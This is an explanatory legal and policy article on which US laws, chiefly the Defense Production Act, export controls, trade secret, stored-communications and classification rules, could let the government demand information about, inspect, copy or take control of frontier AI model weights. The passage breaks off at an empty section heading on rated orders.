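# US government legal powers to compel access to, or custody of, frontier AI model weights

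## What the government could demand, and what a copy of the weights gives it

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic sets these billions or trillions of numbers by training the model on a very large set of examples. It then usually keeps the weights on its own or a cloud provider's machines, and customers use the model over the internet without access to them. Several legal powers might let the US government examine the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), copy them, or take the model away from its developer. Congress wrote most of these powers decades ago for factories, business records and exports, and how far they apply to weights is largely untested.

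As far as public records show, no order has yet compelled a US developer to deliver weights. However, AP reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to open its technology to unrestricted military use, and that officials warned they might invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. In June, the company suspended two models after officials ordered it to limit foreign access to them, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

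### What is in the file, and how big it is

A model's weights determine what output it gives for a given input, as NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, explained in a 2024 report. They are stored as arrays of numbers. Most US developers keep their weights private, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes its own, and the chipmaker AMD (2026) counted 497,220 arrays in the files for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The weights contain no readable rules, and for the most part you have to run a model to find out what it will do.

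According to RAND (2024), a research organization that studied how to protect weights, running a copy of the weights also requires computing power for inference (producing outputs from a finished model) and the architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit). The architecture is a weak barrier because RAND judged it harder to secure than the weights and thought a thief might infer it from them anyway. A copy is valuable because inference costs far less than training. RAND estimated inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, though both prices are old.

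The size of the weights file is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and transfers in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second.

Running the model takes much more than a portable drive, because the weights have to be held in the fast memory of specialized chips. For an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, vLLM's deployment guide, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, lists 16 data-center chips as the smallest setup that handles long inputs. Newer hardware and more compact storage reduce that number. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter, and AMD ran it on eight accelerators with 288 gibibytes of memory each. Nearly all the weights have to stay loaded because different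 tokens use different parts of the model, even though each token uses only a small part. These open models are stand-ins, since US developers seldom publish the size of their best systems, though RAND also put frontier weights in the terabytes. A federal agency could find a few such servers without much trouble.

Getting a copy back is harder. A copy is identical to the original and leaves it intact, so an owner who gets a drive back cannot tell what was done with its contents. NTIA observed that developers who publish weights cannot rescind access or moderate use, because people who have downloaded a file can keep sharing it after a website removes it. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. A single copy in a guarded government building is safer than a public release, but only because it is guarded, since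 an ordinary weight file has no expiry date and no link back to its developer.

### Five things a demand could seek

A demand "for the model" could mean quite different things. In rising order of what the government ends up holding, they are:

1. **Information about the weights.** The developer answers questions about who holds copies, how it protects them and what safety tests found. A 2023 executive order on AI had the Commerce Department require answers of this sort, as Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, describe. The government learns that a worrying model exists and where it is, and gains no ability to run it. The new exposure is the answers themselves, since a thief would like to read them too.

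2. **Hosted access.** Officials send inputs and read outputs while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines. This is enough for most ordinary work and for a good deal of testing. The developer can log requests, filter them and cut them off, which also means that it may see what the government is asking, and for an intelligence agency that is a serious exposure. The developer's own risk is smaller, mainly that someone trains an imitation on the outputs.

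3. **Inspection in place.** Examiners work on the weights themselves, on systems that the developer controls. They can check that the model under test is the one in service, study its internal computations, and retrain it a little to remove its safeguards and see what it does without them. RAND pointed out that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights, so an interface can permit the work and still obstruct copying. More people and more accounts now sit close to the weights, however, and some secrets need no file to escape: an engineer can carry an architecture out in their head.

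4. **Custody of a copy.** The government has the weights and can run them on its own hardware, without the developer's filters, logs or permission, for as long as it likes. It can retrain them for its own purposes and keep its data to itself. There are now two places from which to steal the model, and the developer can secure only one of them. If officials misuse their copy, quite possibly nobody outside will notice.

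5. **Exclusive control.** The government has the weights, and the developer has lost them or may no longer use them. Officials alone decide who runs the model. Customers lose a service and the developer loses its product, along with any check that came from a second party being able to run the same system. The risk of theft might actually fall if the developer's copies really disappear, but confirming that they have is the recall problem again, this time with the government as the worried party.

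Real arrangements do not always fit a single step. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which sits on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI had agreed to the deployment, so the government did not compel it. The weights must be on the machine for it to run the model, but the government has custody only if it can keep or copy the file, and the file's location alone does not show that it can.

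The government can also forbid a developer to export or release a model without taking possession of anything. Such a ban may hurt the developer as much as a seizure would, but it leaves the government holding no more than before, so it doesn't belong on a scale that ranks demands by what the government obtains.

### Why the government might want weights, and why developers resist

Military use is the most obvious motive. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Anthropic's Claude models at defense and national security agencies. Hosted access on an approved network could support much of this work. Custody becomes attractive when the network has no outside connection, the requests are too secret for a company to see, or the developer's usage rules forbid what the military wants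 to do.

Testing usually doesn't require the government to take a copy of the weights. Examiners can use hosted access to see how the released model behaves. To estimate the worst case, with the safeguards removed, they would need to work on the weights themselves, but they could do so where the weights are already held. Investigators might also want weights as evidence, for instance to establish how a version the developer has since replaced would have responded on a particular day. That requires an unaltered copy, but someone else could keep it.

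The other motives concern who else gets the model. RAND argued that security plans for frontier models have to consider high-priority operations by foreign states, a threat that discussions of commercial companies often leave out. A government that doubted a developer could withstand such an operation might want to move the weights somewhere safer. That concern supports better security at the developer, or perhaps exclusive control, but it is a poor reason to take custody of a second copy, which only gives attackers another target. If the aim is to deny the model to a rival country or to the public, a ban achieves that without a transfer.

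Developers have a large commercial reason to resist, since the weights are the product of their spending on data, research and computing, and a leak could give all of that to a competitor. Some of their objections concern how the government might use the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has raised the dangers of fully autonomous armed drones and AI-assisted mass surveillance, AP reported. The Pentagon says it has no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Under hosted access, a developer can block a use it has prohibited, but once the government has custody of the weights, the developer can at best sue for breach of contract. The developer would also bear the consequences of a leak from a building it has no right to enter.

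### The legal forms a demand can take

A company can refuse a request, so the government needs a legal instrument to compel the company to comply. The basic kinds of instrument differ in who issues them and when the company can object.

| Kind | Who issues it | What it does to a company | How the company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it | Sets a standing duty for every company that fits the definition | Sue to overturn the rule |
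| Executive order | The President | Directs agencies, which then act on the company | Sue the officials who carry it out |
| Subpoena | A court, a grand jury, a congressional committee or an authorized agency | Requires it to produce records, objects or testimony | Usually, ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand before complying |
| Warrant | A judge, normally on a showing of probable cause | Lets officers search and take things themselves | Mostly afterwards |
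| Procurement order | An agency using the President's DPA powers | Requires it to accept a government order and put it first | Reject the order on certain grounds, or go to court |
| Emergency order | The President, or an official acting for him, once the conditions in an emergency statute hold | Varies by statute, from blocking transactions to taking over equipment | Go to court, often after the order takes effect |

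Foreign-intelligence orders and national security letters, which the FBI can issue for certain customer records, are specialized relatives of the warrant and the subpoena.

The executive order is the easiest of these to overrate, because the President's signature does not by itself create a duty for a private company. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. An order can also be revoked, as President Trump did with the 2023 AI order at the start of his second term.

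The leading case arose in April 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a nationwide strike was to begin. He relied on his general powers as President and Commander in Chief, not on a specific statute. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure. According to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the President's power to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the ...", and the Court found it in neither. Two statutes, one of them the DPA as it then stood, did allow the President to take property under certain conditions, but the government conceded that those conditions had not been met and described the DPA's procedure as too cumbersome for the crisis. The wartime need for steel did not make up for the missing authority,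 and presumably the importance of an AI model would not either.

The statute behind a demand matters more than the demand's form, and one statute can support several forms. Section 705 of the DPA, on which the 2023 order appears to have relied, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as Bullock and colleagues note. Whichever form officials choose, the section covers only information. Which powers the government can use to obtain model weights therefore depends on whether the weights count as information in that sense, as a product, or as some other kind of property.

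## How US law classifies model weights

No federal statute classifies model weights for every legal purpose. Congress and the agencies used different terms for each power, so the same file might be a product under one law, technology under another and a customer's stored data under a third.

### Materials, services and critical technology in the DPA

The strongest powers in the Defense Production Act let the President direct "materials, services, and facilities", so a demand for weights has to fall under one of those terms. The Act defines "materials" broadly, at 50 U.S.C. 4552, to include commodities, articles, components, products and "items of supply", as well as technical information "ancillary to the use" of such things.

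The government can argue that weights are a product, or at least the main component of one, and that the definition doesn't require a product to be physical. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that agencies already use DPA priority orders to buy software. A developer can answer that the other terms in the definition describe physical goods, and that Congress included technical information only as an accessory to them. It can add that it sells access to a model and has never supplied the weights to anyone. The wording probably favors the government, but no court has decided the question.

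Hosted access fits better under "services". Civic Source's text of *50 U.S.C. § 4552* defines that term to include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" developing, producing, delivering or using certain items, as well as other national defense programs. Running a model for a military customer fits that definition. A copy of the weights fits less well because it remains after the effort ends, although someone must copy and deliver it. Retraining is harder to classify. Rozenshtein notes that the government could describe it as the "development" of a critical technology item, but doubts that courts would necessarily accept this.

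The text that Justia publishes defines a "critical technology item" as "materials directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology". The President can make any technology, including AI, a "critical technology" by designating it as essential to the national defense. A frontier model's weights would still have to qualify as "materials", which the President cannot establish by designation.

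### Technology or software in export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commodities, software and technology. The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and a program as "a sequence of instructions" that a computer can carry out. Weights fit this definition badly because they are numbers and contain no instructions. Separate code reads them and does the arithmetic.

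"Technology" means information necessary for the development, production, use or operation of an item, among other activities. Nobody can operate a model without its weights, so they seem to qualify, although you could object that the weights are most of the item itself, not information about it. BIS classified weights as technology when it created an entry for them in January 2025. It numbered the entry 4E091, and in its list of controlled items an E marks technology, while a D marks software.

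The definitions also distinguish a model's weights from hosted access to the model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider was not sending the user "any commodity, software, or technology". By the same reasoning, a customer who receives only a model's answers has not received its weights. BIS has since departed from that guidance for some uses of advanced chips, and WilmerHale questions whether the agency has statutory authority to do so.

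Whichever classification applies, export law governs where model weights may go and who may see them, but it imposes no general duty to give the government a copy.

### The short life of 4E091

The 4E091 entry was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and the most advanced models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The threshold was based on the amount of computing used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

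Open-weight models were exempt, as the law firm King & Spalding explained. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, also includes data center guidelines that disclaim any effect on "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer could therefore publish weights that it would have needed a license to send to some foreign customers. The exemption is consistent with export law, which generally does not restrict published information, but it meant that 4E091 did not ban the release of dangerous models.

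The rule's controls on closed weights extended to weights trained abroad in facilities that used controlled US chips, and to fine-tuned or compressed versions. Companies headquartered in listed countries could receive weights without an individual license if they stored them in a facility that met security standards. Those standards required dedicated storage devices and limits on how fast data could leave through any interface. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict access to specific functions, such as running or fine-tuning the model.

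None of this took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months. BIS sent a rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew the submission in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In a May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the entry was still legally in effect and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced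 rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed both 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad.

Export classification 4E091 no longer controls model weights. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the Commerce Department can require a license by writing privately to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that this is roughly what happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

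### Trade secrets and stored data

The label "trade secret" fits model weights best. The definition in 18 U.S.C. 1839 covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, however stored, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The weights of a closed frontier model meet both conditions unless the developer's security is very poor, but published weights meet neither.

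Trade secret status gives the government no power to obtain the weights. It mainly helps the developer, who can sue a thief. It is a weak defense against officials because the chapter of the criminal code that allows such suits also exempts otherwise lawful government activity. It may be more useful as support for a claim that the weights are property under the Constitution.

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law, governs how investigators obtain customers' data from online service providers. It distinguishes the "contents" of a communication, defined as its "substance, purport, or meaning", from "records" about a customer, such as names, payment details and login times. Weights are not records of that sort, and whether they are contents depends on where they are stored.

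A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines isn't holding them for a customer, so the Act has little bearing on them and investigators would need an ordinary warrant or subpoena. If a cloud company stores the weights, the developer is the customer. The weights might then count as the contents of a communication, and investigators could serve a warrant on the cloud company instead of the developer. Weights are an unusual kind of communication because nobody sent them to anyone, but the Act covers some material that a provider's computers create by processing what a customer has transmitted, which arguably includes weights trained on rented chips.

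### Why copyright in weights is uncertain

Copyright protects "original works of authorship", and it is unclear whether weights have an author. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and no person chooses their values. The expense of training doesn't strengthen the case for copyright, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, that a work needs at least a little creativity and that hard work is no substitute.

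Developers can argue that copyright protects weights because engineers choose the training data, the model's structure and the goal of training, and so shape the result much as a photographer shapes a picture that a camera records. They can also cite the statutory definition of a computer program, which includes instructions used "indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result. But copyright excludes processes and systems, and the engineers' choices may amount to designing a process whose output they could not foresee. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. required a human author, but the applicant had named a machine as the sole author, so the court did not decide how much human direction is enough. A model can also memorize passages from its training data, in which case part of the file may be a copy of somebody else's work.

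Whether copyright protects model weights has little effect on the government's access to them. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a copyright owner whose work the federal government infringes can sue for money but cannot get an order to stop the copying. Even a developer with a valid copyright in its weights would therefore need another ground for refusing to deliver them.

### Why dangerous weights are not automatically classified

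Under Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information, only an authorized official may classify information. The subject must fall within a listed category, and the official must expect that disclosure would damage national security. The information must also be "owned by, produced by or for, or ... under the control of" the government.

Weights that a company trains with its own money on its own machines fail the last condition. The risk that a model could help disable a power grid is relevant only to the expected damage. The President could rewrite the order, but he would face the same problem Truman faced when he seized the steel mills. Weights that a contractor trains for an agency meet the last condition because they are "produced ... for" the government.

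People sometimes cite two laws as ways around this limit. The first is the Atomic Energy Act, which defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, or its use for energy. The definition does not require the government to own or control the data, so on its face a private person's ideas about a bomb are secret from the moment they exist. The government tested this theory in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to block *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no appeals court ruled on the theory.

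If a model with its safeguards removed could reliably produce a workable nuclear weapon design, the government could argue that its weights contain Restricted Data, in encoded form, under the Atomic Energy Act. The developer would reply that the weights as a whole encode language, code and everything else in the training data, and that nobody can identify which numbers hold the design. The government's argument is reasonable for a model trained on weapons data but much weaker for a general one, and it would not apply to cyberattack or biological weapons capabilities. Even if the argument succeeded, the Act would restrict who could hold or share the weights, but that alone would not require the developer to deliver them to an agency. Bullock and colleagues rated use of the Act for AI oversight "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation.

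The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a worse fit for model weights because its process starts with a patent application, and a developer that keeps its weights as a trade secret has no reason to put them in one. The Act lets the patent commissioner order an applicant to keep an invention secret when a defense agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The order normally lasts up to a year, and the commissioner can renew it. It might cover a training method that a company tried to patent, but not weights that the company never submitted.

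Once an agency holds a copy of the weights, it can argue that they are under its control and, if the other conditions are met, classify them. That argument is imperfect, because the order defines control in terms of the agency that originates the information, and the agency did not originate the weights. It would have a stronger case for classifying a version it retrained on classified data, its test results, and its logs of how officials used the model.

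Classifying the agency's copy of the weights would bind its employees and cleared contractors. It might not bind the developer, which created the weights itself and did not receive them from the government. The developer could then keep treating its identical copy as a commercial product, unless it had signed a contract that prevented this.

| Legal category | Do weights fit? | What that opens | How settled |
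|---|---|---|---|
| "Materials" (DPA) | Arguably, as a product or component | Orders to supply or allocate a copy | Untested |
| "Services" (DPA) | Hosted access fits well, a delivered copy poorly | Orders to run the model, perhaps to retrain it | Fairly firm for hosted access, disputed for retraining |
| "Critical technology item" (DPA) | Only if the President designates the technology and weights are materials | Orders for services connected with the item | Untested |
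| "Technology" (EAR) | Probably | Export licensing, but no delivery to the government | BIS took this view in 2025; 4E091 is now gone |
| "Software" (EAR) | Poorly, though the code that runs them fits | Export licensing | Untested |
| Trade secret | Yes, while the owner keeps them secret | No access power; claims for the owner | Largely settled |
| "Contents" (Stored Communications Act) | Perhaps, when a cloud company stores them | A warrant served on the cloud company | Untested |
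| "Records" (Stored Communications Act) | No | Customer account details only | Fairly clear |
| Copyrighted work | Uncertain | No access power; a claim for money if the government infringes | Open |
| Classified information | Not while privately made and held | Secrecy rules for a copy in custody | Clear for private weights, less so for the government's copy |
| Restricted Data | Only so far as they hold nuclear data | Limits on holding and sharing | One 1979 trial-court ruling, not about AI |
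| Invention under a secrecy order | No, unless a patent application discloses them | A ban on disclosure | Fairly clear |

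## Defense Production Act reporting and inspection powers, and their use on AI in 2023

In 2023, the Biden administration used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers answer questions about their model weights, but it did not ask for the weights themselves. Section 705 also lets officials inspect "property", so a later administration might try to use it to get access to the weights.

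### How section 705 works

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President obtain information from any person or company, including by subpoena, require reports and record-keeping, take sworn testimony, and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". A demand to an AI developer would probably come from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that also runs export controls, because President Obama delegated the power to Commerce in a 2012 order and Commerce passed it on to BIS. BIS can send a demand without a judge's approval.

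The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the DPA or the regulations and orders under it. This test is loose, since officials don't need to suspect a violation. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. But a demand with no connection to national defense, such as one meant only to protect consumers from bad products, should still fail.

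The section also requires the President to issue regulations that limit when officials can use it. Before an inquiry begins, someone with proper authority must define its scope and purpose, and officials must be assured that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for Commerce, has already examined a model with the developer's consent, the developer could argue under the second condition that the government has the data it needs.

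If a company refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to testify, produce documents, or both. The company can then argue that the demand goes beyond what the Act allows. If it loses and still refuses, the court can punish it for contempt. Even before a court order, willful failure to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a frontier developer, but the prison term might worry the executive who signed the refusal.

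Section 706 adds a broader remedy, letting the government seek a court order enforcing compliance or an injunction against anyone who has violated the Act or is about to. The subpoena remedy in section 705 mentions only testimony and documents, so if a company turned inspectors away from its data center, the government would probably go to court under section 706.

### What the 2023 order asked developers to report

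In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. The order defined these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Models met this definition even if the developer had added safeguards.

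Section 4.2 of the order required these companies to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated threats;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests (deliberate attempts to find flaws and dangerous capabilities), and what the company had done about the results.

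The reporting duty initially applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A separate duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It covered clusters whose machines sat in a single data center, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that theoretical maximum, a cluster would take a little under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, though real training runs are well below the maximum speed.

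The usual estimate of the computing used to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token of training data, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need:

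6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 10% below the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer would have to report. The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, so a trillion-parameter model that used a tenth of them at a time would need just 9 × 10²⁴ operations for the 15 trillion tokens. The method of counting operations also matters near the threshold. Commerce later proposed counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and counting them as one would halve all these totals.

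### The first reports, the proposed rule and the revocation

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported on the new requirement in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. BIS later said it had collected information through the survey, but the public learned very little about it. As of July 2024, Bullock and colleagues knew of no published details about the reporting requirements beyond those in the order.

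The survey collected information once, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", so in September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Unlike the 2023 order, the proposal explicitly cited section 705. Companies would notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. The questions would have to cover the order's topics, including possession of the weights, but BIS could add others.

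The proposal raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on their answers. It noted that the 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

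The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and Commerce does not appear to have finalized it afterwards. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later he signed another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

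The revocation ended the instruction for Commerce to collect reports from AI developers, but it did not change section 705. BIS has used the section for many years to survey industries that matter to defense, and still does. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to using additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

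As long as the DPA remains in force, a President could therefore order AI reporting again without new legislation. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to report incidents involving their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group described this as a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalty for failing to comply. Section 705 would be an obvious way to add one.

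### Whether the power reaches the weights themselves

Congress wrote section 705 in 1950, and no court appears to have decided whether it covers model weights. The government could argue that weights are "information", "records", or "property" open to inspection.

The first argument is that model weights are a file of numbers, which is information in the everyday sense, and the section lets the President obtain information by almost any means. A developer can reply that the section lists information alongside reports, records and testimony, which are all ways of learning facts. An official can learn almost nothing from weights until someone runs them. If "information" included any product stored as a file, BIS could use a survey to obtain a copy of any software in the country from its maker.

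The structure of the Act also favors the developer. Title I contains separate powers over products, with their own conditions, and the government would hardly need them for software if section 705 were enough. The original Act also had a title that let the President requisition property, but it lapsed in 1953, and only Titles I, III and VII remain in the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950*. It would be odd if section 705, which covers investigations, had preserved part of that power. The government can answer that some things, such as blueprints, are both products and information. That's true, but a blueprint describes how to make a product, whereas a copy of the weights can be used as the product itself.

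The "records" argument is dangerous for developers because it could give the government custody of their weights. Courts have long treated electronic files as documents that a subpoena can reach, so a weights file might qualify. Under section 705, a company need not produce its records away from the place where it usually keeps them if it first supplies a certified "true copy", or agrees with the government on what they contain. That provision saves a company some trouble when the record is a paper ledger, but a true copy of weights gives the government the weights themselves, and the company can use the alternative only if the government agrees. The developer's best response is that the provision concerns "documentary evidence", and that weights are not evidence of anything in an industry study.

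Inspection is the government's most promising route, since the section covers "property" without limiting the kind. A data center is "premises" and the servers in it are property, so officials could probably enter, see how the developer stores the weights, read the access logs and check which version of the model is in service. They would have more trouble inspecting the weights file itself, since learning anything from it means running the model or studying its internal computations. They could argue that the right to inspect a machine includes the right to switch it on. The developer could respond that the federal rules for civil lawsuits list inspecting, copying, testing and sampling separately, which suggests that a right to inspect does not automatically include the others.

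I doubt a court would be very strict about ordinary testing on the developer's machines, but retraining a model to remove its safeguards goes further than inspection normally does. Taking a copy away goes further still. The government's best reply is that it has seized nothing, because the developer keeps the original. But the section uses "obtain" for information and "inspection" for property, and an inspector who leaves with a permanent, working copy has obtained the property.

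A demand for a copy of the weights must also be linked to the Act, which is another obstacle. To judge whether US industry can support the national defense, officials need to know what a model can do and how well the developer protects it. They don't usually need a copy to learn either. The President has discretion over what is "appropriate", and courts might defer to him, but he would still need some reason why only a copy would be enough. He might instead demand reports on tests that officials had specified. The 2023 order asked for the results of red-team tests and did not order companies to perform new ones, so it is unclear whether "reports" can include tests that a company has not yet run.

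Section 705 therefore supports requiring a company to answer questions about the weights and, less clearly, inspecting them where they are stored. It is a weak basis for taking custody of a copy. It provides no basis for taking exclusive control, because nothing in it allows the President to deprive a company of what he inspects.

### Whether the Act allows regulatory reporting at all

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups thought even the 2023 questions went too far, and questioned whether the order was lawful. One complaint, quoted by Bullock and colleagues, was that the Act "is about production… not restriction". Another was that AI did not present a national emergency.

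Bullock and colleagues found both arguments legally dubious. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding or machining the parts. There was also a loose precedent from 2018, when BIS used the section to study the supply chain of the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft. More than ten pages of its report covered what the manufacturers paid for physical and cyber security.

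Commerce justified the questions on grounds of both production and safety. In the Federal Register notice, it said that makers of military equipment were beginning to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether suitable models would be available, reliable and secure. But when its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the same rule, it said the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like the purpose of a regulation than of a supplier survey.

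The critics have some historical support. When President George H.W. Bush signed the Act's renewal in 1992, he objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His statement was never binding, and it is harder to rely on now because the 2003 amendment expressly permits industry studies. The indefinite duty to report is more open to criticism, because earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one time. Grabow (2026) argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. That is mainly a reason for Congress to narrow the Act, since Congress wrote the broad definition.

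No company appears to have challenged the reporting requirement in court before the revocation. Based on the statute's text, I think the government would probably have won a case limited to the reporting questions. A demand to examine weights would be harder to defend if officials wanted to decide whether a developer could release its model, because section 705 contains no power to license products. The government would have a better case if the military already depended on the model and officials wanted to check it for tampering.

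## Defense Production Act orders to supply a model

Title I of the Defense Production Act covers products and services, so it is a more natural basis than section 705 for demanding a model. It lets the government require a company to accept a contract and put it ahead of other work. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, almost certainly meaning Title I. The dispute was over what the military could do with the company's models, and as far as public reports show, officials did not ask for the weights.

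### What Title I authorizes

Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. 4511), the President can do the following when he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense:

- give certain contracts and orders priority over all others;
- require any company he finds "capable of their performance" to accept those contracts and carry them out;
- "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which means deciding who receives them, how much they get and on what conditions.

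Contracts of employment are exempt. The government can order a company's product, but it can't use Title I to draft the company's engineers.

Priority orders are routine. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* cites a GAO count of more than 2.5 million contracts and orders that carried a government priority rating between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. Allocation is much rarer. The government used it during the Korean War to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. According to Rozenshtein, James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that officials have barely used it since.

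### Whether the government must first find a shortage

Subsection (b) of the statute requires the President to find a material "scarce and critical" only when he wants "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". He must then also find that defense needs cannot be met in any other way without a significant disruption of that market. Some descriptions, including the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), apply the "scarce and critical" requirement more broadly than the text does, suggesting that the President must meet it before using any part of Title I.

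The history supports the narrower reading. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress amended the subsection in 1953 to keep the power for defense production but generally end it for the civilian market, except in special cases of shortage. President Trump made the finding in March 2020 for protective equipment and ventilators, in an order that let the health secretary control their distribution to civilians.

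The Pentagon would need no finding of scarcity to order a model for its own use, but the President would probably need one to decide which civilian customers could have the model. It is uncertain whether that requirement applies if the customers only have hosted access, because section 101(b) of the Act mentions materials but not services.

### How a rated order works

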